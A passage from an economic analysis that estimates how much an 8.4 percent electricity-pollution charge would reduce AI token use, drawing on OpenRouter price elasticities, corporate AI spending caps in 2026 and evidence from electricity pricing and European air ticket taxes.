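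Shares always add up to 100 percent, so they can't show whether the sale also led people to use more AI overall, but the growth figures allow a rough check. Terra and Luna's combined share rose about 11-fold, while their combined tokens rose less than 13.8-fold, the increase for the faster-growing of the two. Total use on OpenRouter therefore grew by at most about 24 percent, or a third if the published shares have the largest possible rounding errors.

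The platform was growing about that fast anyway. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid use rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, which works out to about 26 percent every 19 days. The discounts may have increased total use a little, but no such effect is visible in the figures.

Timing also makes the two elasticities unreliable. OpenAI had released the models on July 9, so the comparison period covers the weeks when developers were still trying them out. Sol came out on the same day and grew little, which is some evidence that newness alone didn't cause the jump. But the temporary sale and the permanent price cut came three days apart, and they should have different effects. Developers had a reason to bring work forward before the sale ended, and to rebuild their software around Luna if they expected its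 lower list price to last.

### A year of falling prices

Some estimates cover much more of the market by comparing total use with average prices over several months. The first three rows of the table give far larger elasticities than the studies of individual sellers do. The last column is a simple calculation that attributes the whole increase in use to the fall in price.

| Customers | Change in price per token | Growth in tokens | Implied elasticity |
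|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp's platform | −43% | 11.1-fold | 4.3 |
| Bain's estimate for 2025 | −50% | 5.5-fold | 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | −83% | 44-fold | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks to mid-November 2026 | −28% | 1.39-fold | 1.0 |

The figures for Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and tracks business spending, come from the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, and are not quite consistent. Tunguz also reports that spending grew 4.7-fold. Dividing that by the 11.1-fold growth in usage implies that the price fell 58 percent, which would make the elasticity 2.8. The Bain estimate comes from Fortune (2026).

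None of these is a true elasticity, because demand was also growing for other reasons. Bain attributes the growth in tokens partly to companies moving to newer models and partly to agents, which use more tokens per request as they take on harder tasks. If the price of tokens falls by 40 percent and use grows 5-fold, the simple calculation gives an elasticity of 3.2. But if use would have tripled at the old price because models got better, the price cut accounts only for the rise from 3-fold to 5-fold, and the elasticity is 1.

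The same reasoning helps to rule out some values for OpenRouter. If the elasticity were 2, the 83 percent price fall alone would have raised use about 33-fold, so use would have grown by only about 30 percent from January to November had prices stayed the same. That is hard to believe, because in Lisk's data weekly use tripled in the six months to February 2026 while the posted prices of individual models hardly moved, although cheaper models did arrive. An elasticity of 1 would leave 7.6-fold growth from other causes, and 0.5 would leave 18-fold. Both growth figures are plausible for a year in which agents spread quickly.

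OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, as EconoTimes reported. Customers are unlikely to have become that much less sensitive to price in six months. Other causes of growth probably weakened, which would bring the measure closer to the true elasticity. In the latest four weeks, tokens rose 39 percent and spending stayed flat, which implies an elasticity of about 1. The investor Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes the data as a sign that the Jevons argument is failing and writes that the elasticity is falling toward zero, but it is the growth in spending that is falling to zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that customers ignored the price.

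Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, reaches a similar figure from Google's token volume. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years earlier, which is growth of about 18-fold a year. The cost of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, so the elasticity is about 1.1. The result depends heavily on which price is used, however. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token was fairly stable through 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. By that measure, use grew enormously with almost no change in price. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, points out that no single token price covers the whole market.

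Both sides of the debate have cited monthly business spending. In *Elastic Expectations*, a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) observed that token prices had fallen 40 percent since the end of June, while July spending per employee rose 49 percent among the 1 percent of firms that spend the most on AI. Flight saw this as tentative evidence of elastic demand but acknowledged that good data on prices and quantities are scarce.

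A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the same group's spending had dropped 9.7 percent in August, even though prices were still falling. Spending then recovered, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put it at $10,200 per employee in October, up 9 percent in a month. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had noted that many engineers take time off in August, and Ramp had already raised its July figure once after late transactions came in. Swings like these are very weak evidence of how customers respond to price.

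The rental price of AI chips is probably the best evidence for the Jevons view. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. If tokens got cheaper because each one took less computing, then the higher rents mean that demand for computing grew despite the efficiency gains. But they don't show that cheaper tokens caused the growth, because companies also rent chips to train models, and better models attract customers at any given price.

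### When prices went up

Most of the evidence comes from price cuts, but a charge would raise prices, and demand may respond differently. A price cut mainly brings in new projects, which take time to build. A price rise affects developers who have already built something. Lisk notes that switching models can be costly once developers have tuned their instructions and tools to one. The immediate response to a charge might therefore be smaller than the response to a price cut of the same size, with more of the effect coming later as firms decide not to start new projects.

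One price rise came on August 15, when OpenRouter's sale ended and the price of both Terra and Luna doubled. Their combined daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the sale. Demand surely didn't rise because of the higher price. The models were still catching on, and that growth outweighed any effect of the price. But OpenRouter counted more than 100,000 customers who used the two models during the sale, and only about 32 percent of them used either model in the six days afterward. Many small customers seem to have left while a few very large ones kept increasing their use. Some of those who left may have been occasional users who had no work for the models that week.

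Heavy users also faced a price rise in the spring of 2026, when AI companies began to replace flat fees with metered prices. In April, Anthropic started moving business customers to a $20 fee per person plus a charge for every token, according to the consulting firm BCG. OpenAI began metering Codex, its coding agent, the same month. For an employee who had used a flat-rate plan heavily, the price of an additional token went from zero to the full rate, a much bigger change than an 8.4 percent charge.

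Companies responded mostly by looking for cheaper tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta shut down leaderboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and that Microsoft canceled subscriptions to Claude Code. Other firms made cheaper models the default. The share of Ramp customers' tokens that went to the most advanced models fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Citadel Securities' *Tokenomics* described the same shift to cheaper models in June as customers becoming more sensitive to the total cost of using AI.

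Nobody has estimated an elasticity from these reactions, and doing so would be difficult because the average price customers pay is partly a result of how they respond. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, partly because AI companies cut their prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models.

Switching to a cheaper model affects pollution even when the number of tokens stays the same, because each token takes less computing. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that premium models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest tier and score about a fifth higher on an intelligence index. Tunguz argues that cheaper tiers will pick up the work that high prices drive away from premium models, so total computing will keep growing. That would happen only if the added use outweighed the drop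 in computing per token.

An 8.4 percent rise would add $3.36 to the price of a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 and 4.2 cents for a million from Haiku 5.5. A developer who moved a job from Fable to Haiku would avoid nearly all of the charge and probably use much less electricity, but the token count would not change. An elasticity measured in tokens therefore understates how much a charge could reduce electricity use. The understatement should be modest at 8.4 percent, because that developer already uses Fable despite a much larger price difference.

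### The fall in use from an 8.4 percent rise

If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, a price rise of *r* reduces use to (1 + *r*)^−*ε* of its former level. With an elasticity of 1, an 8.4 percent rise reduces use to 1/1.084, or 92.3 percent, of its former level. The table also covers Virginia's tax rate, the charge for coal power, and the smaller price rise that results when computing is only part of a token's price.

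| Price rise | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Virginia's rate, $11 per MWh) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 5% ($101 per MWh, computing is 60% of price) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| 8.4% ($101 per MWh, whole cost rise) | 0.8% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 15.8% ($190 per MWh, coal) | 1.5% | 7.1% | 13.6% | 25.4% |

For a charge on all data centers, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 looks most likely over the first year or so. The estimate of 1.11 for a single host includes switching that a general price rise would not cause, so it is better treated as an upper limit. OpenRouter's measure has also been moving toward roughly 1, and it still includes growth from other causes. An elasticity of 0.1, the column based on Lisk's model, is possible but depends almost entirely on that model's assumptions. Over several years the elasticity could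 exceed 1, because firms would have time to drop plans or choose other tools, but the data don't yet cover a long enough period to tell.

Use would therefore probably fall by 4 to 8 percent if the full 8.4 percent reached customers, and by less if sellers absorbed part of it. If use kept growing as fast as it did in OpenRouter's latest four weeks, growth would offset a 7.7 percent fall in about a week, so a government would need a comparison group, such as similar customers in a country without the charge, to measure the effect.

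These percentages apply to users who pay per token. Suppose half of the computing that serves customers goes to these metered users, and the other half to subscribers and free users whose marginal price stays at zero. A 7.7 percent fall in metered use would then reduce the total by less than 4 percent, unless companies also tightened limits on their other plans.

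## Usage records and which uses a higher price would remove

A 4 to 8 percent fall in metered use could mean less spam or fewer tutoring sessions. No public dataset tracks individual tasks through a price rise, so the evidence on which uses would disappear is indirect. It comes from what customers pay for different kinds of work and from how companies responded in 2026 when their AI bills exceeded their budgets.

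### What customers pay for different kinds of work

OpenRouter sorts a random sample of its requests into categories such as programming, health and trivia. Demirer and colleagues calculated from this sample the average price customers in each category paid per million prompt tokens (the text they send to a model) in the month to December 6, 2025. Customers paid $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal requests.

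The researchers attribute the gap to willingness to pay for better models. The models that customers chose for programming averaged 0.51 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 0.32 for translation. Willingness to pay is a reasonable explanation of which models people pick, but it doesn't show that a charge would push out legal work before SEO.

The price someone pays is only a minimum for what the work is worth to them. At 16 cents per million tokens, a model can read a 300-page contract of about 150,000 tokens for 2.4 cents. An 8.4 percent price rise would add a fifth of a cent, and a tenant who would otherwise pay a lawyer $200 would hardly stop using the model over that. The same percentage rise would add 12 cents per million tokens for SEO work, where the starting price is higher, and 1.3 cents for legal work.

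SEO also shows how private and social value can differ. If an AI-written page moves one plumber from second to first in the search results, another plumber drops to second. The person searching gains only if the plumber who moved up is better. Much of the benefit the winner pays for therefore comes at the loser's expense, although some SEO makes useful pages easier to find.

The category prices have other weaknesses. They leave out the text that models write, which typically costs about three times as much per token as the text they read. Translation is the most concentrated category on OpenRouter, so its 17 cents may mostly be the price of one popular company's models. A law firm that buys directly from an AI company doesn't appear in the data.

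### Moving to a cheaper model

A customer who faces a higher price can switch to a cheaper model for the same task. The Indiana Office of Technology publishes the cost of a typical chat, with 2,000 tokens sent and 1,000 received, on models its users can choose. The table below shows how many of these chats $19 would buy before and after an 8.4 percent price rise.

| Model | Cost per chat | Added by 8.4% | Chats for $19, before | Chats for $19, after |
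|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.07¢ | 0.006¢ | 27,143 | 25,040 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25¢ | 0.02¢ | 7,600 | 7,011 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4¢ | 0.12¢ | 1,357 | 1,252 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.5¢ | 0.29¢ | 543 | 501 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.0¢ | 0.59¢ | 271 | 250 |

Suppose an employee has $19 a month and spends all of it on 271 Fable chats. After the price rise, the employee could stay within $19 by dropping 21 chats, or by moving 26 to Sonnet and still getting all 271 questions answered. The employee would presumably move the chats where a weaker answer matters least, which are not necessarily the chats about the least important subjects. Moving them would change the mix of models but not the mix of tasks.

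Most customers already choose models weaker than the best available. Demirer and colleagues report that in December 2025, the median token on OpenRouter went to a model scoring about 0.44 on the index. The 90th-percentile score was about 0.6, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The researchers warn that the index isn't a precise scale, but the gap suggests that many customers don't think the strongest model is worth its price.

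The remaining use of top models can account for most of the electricity. Suppose 90 percent of tokens go to a small model and 10 percent to a large one that uses 20 times as much electricity per token. The large model then accounts for 69 percent of the electricity. Moving half of its work to the small model would cut total electricity use by a third without anyone giving up a task. Dropping a tenth of the small model's work would save only 3 percent.

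An 8.4 percent charge would move much less than half of that work, because people who choose the large model already pay many times more for it. Firms also seem reluctant to match models to tasks. In Microsoft Azure data up to mid-2025, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their work. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, yet Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models.

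Some firms have since automated the choice of model. Accenture, a consulting firm, built an "AI Token Navigator" to route work among models, according to Fortune (2026). Software like this could respond to a charge without any employee noticing a price.

Shortening the answers is less promising, because agents mostly reread text. 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* describes a plugin that makes models reply in clipped phrases. Trimming what agents read can raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which removing 38 percent of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra steps to find what was missing.

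### Free users and subscribers

A price rise would not reach most people, because more than 90 percent of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky.

Free users account for a much smaller share of AI's electricity use than of its users. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten messages a day at 0.6 watt-hours apiece, the messages would draw 250 megawatts on average, around 1 percent of the tens of gigawatts that AI draws worldwide. The estimate leaves out images, long documents and other companies' chatbots, but even a total several times as large would be a small share. Free chatbots use little power partly because they do only limited reasoning before they answer.

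Subscribers who run agents all day are a bigger gap in the price signal because they pay a flat fee. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI on plans that cost $100 each. If that computing cost each company $500 a month, an 8.4 percent charge would add $42, but Willison's next request would still be free.

The companies would have to recover the money somehow, and advertising could easily cover the pollution charge on free chat. The charge comes to about 6 cents per thousand messages. If an advertiser paid $5 for a thousand views, one ad in every 80 messages would cover it.

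Tighter usage limits would make some people choose which uses to cut back. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) model a user who divides tokens among many tasks. The user allocates more tokens to tasks they value more, but gives some to every task they value because the first tokens used on a task are the most useful. In the version of the model with an explicit solution, a user who uses 80 tokens on one task and 20 on another would use 72 and 18 if their total were cut by 10 percent. A higher price per token would also reduce token use on both tasks by the same proportion, so neither task would disappear.

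Someone asking a chatbot for advice could plausibly respond to a higher price by asking two follow-up questions instead of three. Trimming use this way fits agents less well, because half a bug fix may be worth nothing. A cutoff, where the charge removes whole tasks near break-even, is more realistic for them.

Providers don't tighten limits equally, however. Orosz (2026) reported that Anthropic and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were limiting less profitable individual users to serve businesses, whose spending had grown about tenfold in a few months. Such limits remove the use that earns the provider least, so a student might have to stop work on a thesis project while a company's routine code review continues.

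A provider can also set a smaller model as the default. Until June 2026, Copilot subscribers who used up their allowance could finish their work on a cheaper model, which took less computing. GitHub removed this option when it changed its billing (GitHub, 2026).

### Token budgets and metered billing in 2026

GitHub's old plans charged the same for a quick question as for an agent that worked alone for hours. Since June 1, a $10 monthly plan has included $10 of credits, which customers spend at each model's published token rates. They can also buy more credits. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the programmer types are still free.

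GitHub let customers with annual plans keep the old system, which counts requests, but changed how many requests each model uses up. A request to Claude Opus 4.6, a large model, went from counting as 3 requests to 27, while one to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, still counted as a third of a request. Opus therefore went from about 9 times the price of Haiku to about 82 times. An externality charge would change relative prices far less.

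Other companies made similar changes. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Microsoft would bill Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, by the task on top of a $30 monthly license. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* reported that spending at Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token pricing in May. Workato's chief information officer chose not to restrict access and began teaching employees to use older, cheaper models by default.

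Many large companies did set limits. After using up its AI budget for the year in four months, Uber capped each employee at $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (June 2026). Walmart limited the tokens employees could use on its in-house agent. In October, Apple lowered the daily cap to $200 for some engineers and planned caps as low as $25 for some teams, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026). Apple employees who need more must ask senior leaders.

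For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke with more than 50 companies in June and found that most had a hard cap on spending. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, and Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. At many firms, most employees spent far less than the limit. Huang and colleagues think that news reports have exaggerated the cutbacks and that businesses will keep spending.

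When a company caps AI spending in dollars, a charge that raises prices reduces the number of tokens the cap allows. If prices rose 8.4 percent and Uber left its monthly cap at $1,500, an engineer at the limit would get 7.7 percent fewer tokens and have to choose what to drop. An engineer who uses $300 worth would have no reason to change anything. Uber could also raise the cap by $126 a month to offset the increase. That is less than half a percent of pay for the median Uber software engineer in the United States, who earns about $27,500 a month based on the yearly figure Willison quotes.

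### What the companies cut

Accenture targeted token use that its managers considered trivial. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* described leaked audio in which staff discussed the tokens used to convert PDFs into slides, and a manager said that non-engineers were driving consumption. ITPro reported that the firm planned to keep giving engineers plenty of tokens.

In October, a leaked memo said Accenture would fund $29 a month of Claude use per person centrally and charge the rest to project budgets, with authorization. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) notes that Accenture denied having set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach. Charging projects gives the person who knows the work's value a reason to ask whether it is worth paying for. A large US airline goes further and bases each project's token budget on expected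 revenue, according to Huang and colleagues. Both methods favor work that brings in money soon, so they could displace research that has no client yet.

Other firms restricted models rather than tasks. The aerospace manufacturer turned off Claude Opus 4.8 for everyone. A travel technology company made the cheaper Sonnet its default but let employees choose Opus. The second rule protects valuable work better, because an engineer with a hard problem can still pick the stronger model. Some employees also got around their budgets by moving some of their computing to Microsoft's free Copilot chat, where they drafted ideas before using metered tools.

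A spending cap mainly affects the heaviest users, and records from JetBrains, a maker of software development tools, suggest that their use isn't the least valuable. Agarwal and colleagues compared five weeks of token use by 404 JetBrains engineers with the code changes they saved. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they saved only about 10 percent more changes. Up to two fifths of all tokens had no connection with how much the engineer saved that week. That share was 36 percent among the heaviest third of users and 52 percent among the lightest third, so a cap would first affect the people whose token use was most closely related to their output.

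The unconnected tokens weren't all waste. In 89 percent of their evaluations in a company survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for tasks beyond coding, including analyzing data and planning. Those who used an agent only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours in the past week, compared with 10 hours for those who also used it for two or more other kinds of work. When asked how they lost time, about half of those who gave a substantive answer named wrong or poor output. The token count doesn't distinguish an abandoned prototype that taught an engineer something from a useless answer. The engineers also chose their own spending, so the records don't show what would happen under an imposed budget.

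A simulation tests the effect of using fewer tokens more directly, though artificially. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, had one AI model play an employee supervising a second model that repaired software. They told the simulated employee either to keep asking for more work or to get a correct result cheaply. The second instruction cut average use from 21,100 to 9,400 tokens per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

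| Difficulty of the repair | Told to keep asking | Told to economize |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All tasks | 48.8% | 48.2% |

Overall success barely changed, but the decline was entirely in the hard repairs, which may be worth the most to a company. A simulated employee following instructions may behave quite differently from a person with a budget, and a 55 percent cut in tokens is much larger than a charge would cause. Still, the result suggests that cutting tokens across the board can remove valuable work along with the waste.

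Even users who pay for every token may struggle to drop the right tasks, because they don't know what a task will cost until it is finished. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation between coding agents' predictions of their own token use and the actual totals, and every model underestimated. Employees may also disagree with their employer about what is worth doing. An executive quoted by Nolan (2026) said that people tend to automate what they dislike rather than what creates value.

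The 2026 cutbacks are weak evidence that higher prices remove the least valuable work, because companies mostly moved work to cheaper models and capped heavy users. Accenture's attempt to discourage trivial tasks comes closest to what theory predicts, but managers decided which tasks were trivial instead of leaving users to respond to a higher price.

### Low spending and low income

Willingness to pay depends on income, so a charge would remove some uses that matter a great deal to people with little money. Budgets also limit what small firms can buy. According to Huang and colleagues, companies at the 99th percentile of Ramp's customers spend almost $90,000 per employee a year on AI, while the median company spends $136, although the gap partly reflects what the companies do, since the bigger spenders include AI startups that resell the technology.

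The government could return the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. If US data centers' AI work did about $8 billion of pollution damage in 2025, a charge equal to the damage would have raised about that much, or roughly $23 per US resident. The payment wouldn't weaken the incentive to cut back, because the next metered request would still cost more. For someone who sends ten messages a day to a free chatbot, $23 is about 100 times the charge on a year of messages. It would also pay for almost three months of OpenAI's $8 plan.

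A rebate to individuals would not help a school or clinic that pays for tokens. Exempting such buyers from the charge would remove its incentive to use less electricity, so a fixed credit would work better. A school that spends $10,000 a year on AI could receive $840 to cover an 8.4 percent price rise, and keep all of it even if it moved simple exercises to a smaller model. Officials would still have to decide who qualifies, and other buyers would have a reason to lobby for the same credit.

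Rebates are also less useful if providers respond to the charge by tightening usage limits, as GitHub and Anthropic did when computing ran short. People on free plans would lose access, and those who couldn't afford a subscription could buy it back only if the rebate were large enough. Free users in other countries would face the same limits but receive no US rebate.

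## Studies of price response in electricity, air travel and cryptocurrency mining

Most of the evidence on AI prices covers about a year and comes from a few marketplaces. Economists have studied electricity and air travel for much longer, and several governments have raised the price of flying partly to cut pollution. Cryptocurrency mining is a newer case, but it takes place in buildings much like AI data centers. How well these cases apply to AI depends first on energy's share of each service's cost.

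### Energy's share of the cost

If electricity makes up a share *s* of a service's cost, a 1 percent rise in the price of electricity raises that cost by *s* percent. If sellers pass on the whole increase and the service has a price elasticity of *η* (ignoring the minus sign), use falls by about *s* × *η* percent. Electricity is about 7 percent of the cost of running an AI data center, so with an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent rise in its price would reduce AI use by about 0.07 percent. With the same elasticity, use of a service whose costs were 70 percent electricity would fall by about 0.7 percent.

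A charge of $101 per megawatt-hour (MWh) would raise the price of power in Epoch AI's cost model by 121 percent. Multiplying that by 0.07 gives about 8.5 percent, slightly more than the 7.7 percent calculated earlier, because the rule is exact only for small changes.

Electricity use would fall by more than AI use, since operators can also use less power for each unit of computing. Economists' standard formula for an input such as electricity adds the two responses:

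response of electricity use = *s* × *η* + (1 − *s*) × *σ*

Here *σ* measures how easily firms can replace electricity with other things, such as more efficient chips. If *σ* were 0.2, a guess chosen only to show the arithmetic, the response would be 0.07 + 0.19 = 0.26. The 0.19, almost three-quarters of the electricity saved, would come from more efficient computing, and the 0.07 from people using AI less. A study of electricity use measures both responses together, so its elasticity is not a forecast of how much AI use would fall.

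### How quickly households respond

Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, followed households in Illinois for more than two years after their electricity prices changed. The state had let communities vote to choose a new supplier for their residents. The largest utility, ComEd, was locked into an expensive long-term contract, while its rivals could charge less because of a boom in shale gas. In the 289 communities that switched, residents still got their bills from the same utility but paid less per kilowatt-hour.

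The economists compared each of these communities with five that had not switched but had similar patterns of electricity use in 2008 and 2009. By the end of the first year, prices in the switching communities had fallen by 24 percent relative to the others, and use had risen by 6.1 percent. The elasticity was 0.09 in the first six months and 0.27 two years later, and the economists used a separate model to forecast that it would level off at 0.35 after about ten years. The response probably grew because households can adjust an air conditioner at once but replace one only every decade or so.

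Deryugina and colleagues calculated that a carbon tax would cut electricity use 2.3 to 2.9 times as much with the two-year elasticity as with the six-month one. The tax needed to reduce emissions by 1 percent would therefore be 56 to 65 percent lower than the six-month elasticity implies.

If the elasticity of AI use also tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5, an 8.4 percent price rise would eventually reduce use by 11 percent instead of 4 percent. AI customers would probably respond faster than electricity customers, because a developer can move a job to a cheaper model in far less time than a household takes to replace a refrigerator. Much of their response could come within months. Companies' decisions about which data centers to build and which products to design would take longer.

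Companies might respond to a charge before it took effect. In Illinois, households used 1 to 4 percent more electricity three to five months after the vote, when they knew prices would fall but were still paying the old ones. AI companies sign contracts for buildings and power years ahead, so a charge could affect construction plans as soon as a legislature passed it.

### Which price people notice

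The earlier sections assumed that people respond to the marginal price. Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, found that California households respond to the average price instead. Many utilities there charge more per kilowatt-hour as a household uses more. A customer who pays 13 cents for each of the first 300 kilowatt-hours and 25 cents for each of the next 200 has a marginal price of 25 cents but an average price of 17.8 cents.

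Ito compared households on either side of a border between two electric utilities that runs through six cities in Orange County. The households had similar homes and incomes, but their utilities changed prices at different times. In some years, one utility's marginal price rose relative to the other's while its average price fell relative to the other's. Households reduced their use by about 0.05 percent for each 1 percent rise in the average price, and by 0.09 percent if the rise lasted four months. Once Ito accounted for the average price, the marginal price had no detectable effect.

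This weakens the case for returning the revenue from a charge as a credit on the bill. A 2009 US climate bill proposed that utilities give customers a fixed credit, which would leave the price of the next kilowatt-hour unchanged. Ito pointed out that the credit would lower the total bill, so customers who look at the average price would use more electricity than they would without it.

The credit for schools described earlier has the same weakness. It would leave the school's yearly total unchanged, so an administrator who looked only at that total would have no reason to move simple exercises to a smaller model. Sending the money separately from the AI bill might help, though Ito did not test that.

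Ito's finding applies better to some AI customers than to others. A school or small business with both included credits and metered use gets a bill about as confusing as the Californian electricity bills. A software company that pays by the token can easily look up the price of another token, and its programs can compare models automatically. Electricity buyers at a large data center also watch marginal prices closely, since a small difference is worth millions of dollars.

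### Taxes on flights

Taxes on airline tickets are closer in size to an AI charge, because they raise the price of a service by a modest percentage. Sweden introduced one in April 2018, charging departing passengers 60 kronor (about $7) for a trip within Europe and up to 400 kronor (about $48) for the longest trips. The tax came to about 5.7 percent of the average fare. Wozny (2024), in *Tax Incidence in Heterogeneous Markets*, compared airline bookings from Sweden with bookings from Denmark and Finland, which had no such tax. Airlines added nearly all of the tax to fares, and passenger numbers fell by 9.2 percent.

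If the tax caused the whole decline by raising fares, the elasticity was

ln(1/0.908) / ln(1.057) ≈ 1.7.

Stråle (2021), in *The Effects of the Swedish Aviation Tax on the Demand and Price*, found a much lower figure, 0.76, by studying how passenger numbers on different routes responded to fares. Because heavy demand can itself raise fares, Stråle used only the part of the fare differences that came from distance and the price of jet fuel.

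Both economists found a similar drop in traffic. Stråle built a comparison group from a weighted mix of European countries and estimated that the tax cut international passengers by about 6 percent in the first quarters and 11 percent by the time the pandemic began, while the effect on prices started at about 10 percent and then shrank. Stråle suggests that the tax also had a symbolic effect, making travelers more aware of the climate. Greta Thunberg began her climate campaign in Sweden in 2018, but Stråle found no direct evidence that it explained the decline.

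If AI users were as sensitive to price as these travelers, an 8.4 percent price rise would cut use by 6 percent at Stråle's elasticity and 13 percent at the higher one. The estimate from AI market data was 4 to 8 percent. The figures from flights may be higher partly because a holiday is easier to postpone than work that a company has built around an AI model, and because many travelers pay with their own money.

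Germany's air ticket tax, which began in January 2011 at €8 to €45 a ticket, gives a longer record. In *Did the German aviation tax have a lasting effect on passenger numbers?*, Helmers and van der Werf compared German airports with airports in European countries that had no ticket tax. They estimated the effect with five statistical methods, then ran 175 combinations of methods, data and control variables to test how much the estimate depended on those choices.

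Nearly all 175 combinations showed a significant fall in passengers in the first year, with the five main estimates ranging from 7 to 11 percent. For the second year, only 38 percent gave a significant result, and for the third year none did. By 2019, the main estimates ranged from a fall of 1 percent to one of 16 percent. It is therefore unclear whether the effect faded or other changes in air travel made it impossible to isolate. AI use is growing rapidly, which would make the effect of an AI charge even harder to detect.

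German travelers typically saw the tax only on the detailed receipt, after they had chosen a ticket. They would have noticed the higher total fare, however, so the tax could affect their choices without being listed separately.

Seetaram and colleagues (2014), as described by Helmers and van der Werf, found that the United Kingdom's Air Passenger Duty reduced travel to five of ten destinations. The elasticities were below 1, but they measure the response to a 1 percent change in the tax, not in the ticket price. If the duty is a tenth of the fare, raising it by 1 percent raises the ticket price by only 0.1 percent, so travelers with a price elasticity of 1 would have a tax elasticity of 0.1. This is the same cost-share rule that applies to electricity.

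The evidence on fuel is more mixed. According to the same review, Markham and colleagues (2018) found that Australia's carbon levy of 2012 to 2014 had no effect on domestic flying. González and Hosoda (2016) found that two years after Japan cut its fuel tax by 30 percent, emissions from domestic flights were about 9 percent higher than they would have been without the cut. Fuel is only part of the price of a ticket, as electricity is only part of the price of a token, so a small rise in fuel costs can be hidden by other changes in fares.

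Transport & Environment, a European group that campaigns for higher aviation taxes, studied recent ticket tax increases in the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. Its report, *Recent European aviation ticket taxes show no measurable impact on traffic*, finds no statistical evidence that the increases reduced passenger numbers, but acknowledges that the effects of moderate tax changes are extremely hard to detect while travel is recovering from a pandemic. The finding is evidence against airlines' predictions that traffic will collapse. However, a tax that doesn't change anyone's travel plans can reduce emissions only if the revenue pays for other ways to cut them.

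Sweden abolished its air travel tax in July 2025, which offers a test of removing such a tax. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, passenger numbers fell 1 percent in Sweden in the year before abolition and grew 7 percent in the rest of Europe. In the year after, they grew 6 percent in Sweden and 5 percent in Europe. IATA says it is too soon for a definitive conclusion.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of abolishing the tax. A tax in place since 2018 would have reduced passenger numbers years earlier, so it does not explain why Sweden was still falling further behind in 2025. Some travelers may also have waited for the tax to end. Swedavia (2026), which runs ten Swedish airports, reported that international travel in July 2026 was 4 percent higher than a year earlier, while domestic travel declined, mainly because airlines offered fewer flights. Transport Analysis,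 a government agency, reported in *Competitive situation within Swedish civil aviation 2025* that domestic air travel was 39 percent below its 2019 level and that many routes have only one airline.

### Which trips disappeared

The ticket taxes are the closest available test of whether a charge removes the least valued uses first. Researchers usually separate passengers by type of airport or airline, because they rarely know why a person is flying. At Germany's smaller airports, the first-year fall was 9 to 13 percent, compared with 7 to 11 percent at all airports. The difference is partly because transfer passengers, who made up more than half of departures in Frankfurt and more than a third in Munich, do not pay the tax. Falk and Hagsten (2019) found that the German and Austrian taxes mainly reduced traffic at airports used by low-cost airlines and left large hubs unaffected.

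Bernardo, Fageda and Teixidó-Figueras (2024), in *Flight ticket taxes in Europe*, found that ticket taxes cut low-cost airlines' flights by 12 percent on each route and their carbon emissions by 14 percent. The reduction for all airlines was 5 percent. Passengers paying low fares bore more of the burden, and Bernardo and colleagues conclude that the taxes had a stronger effect on avoidable flights with less added value.

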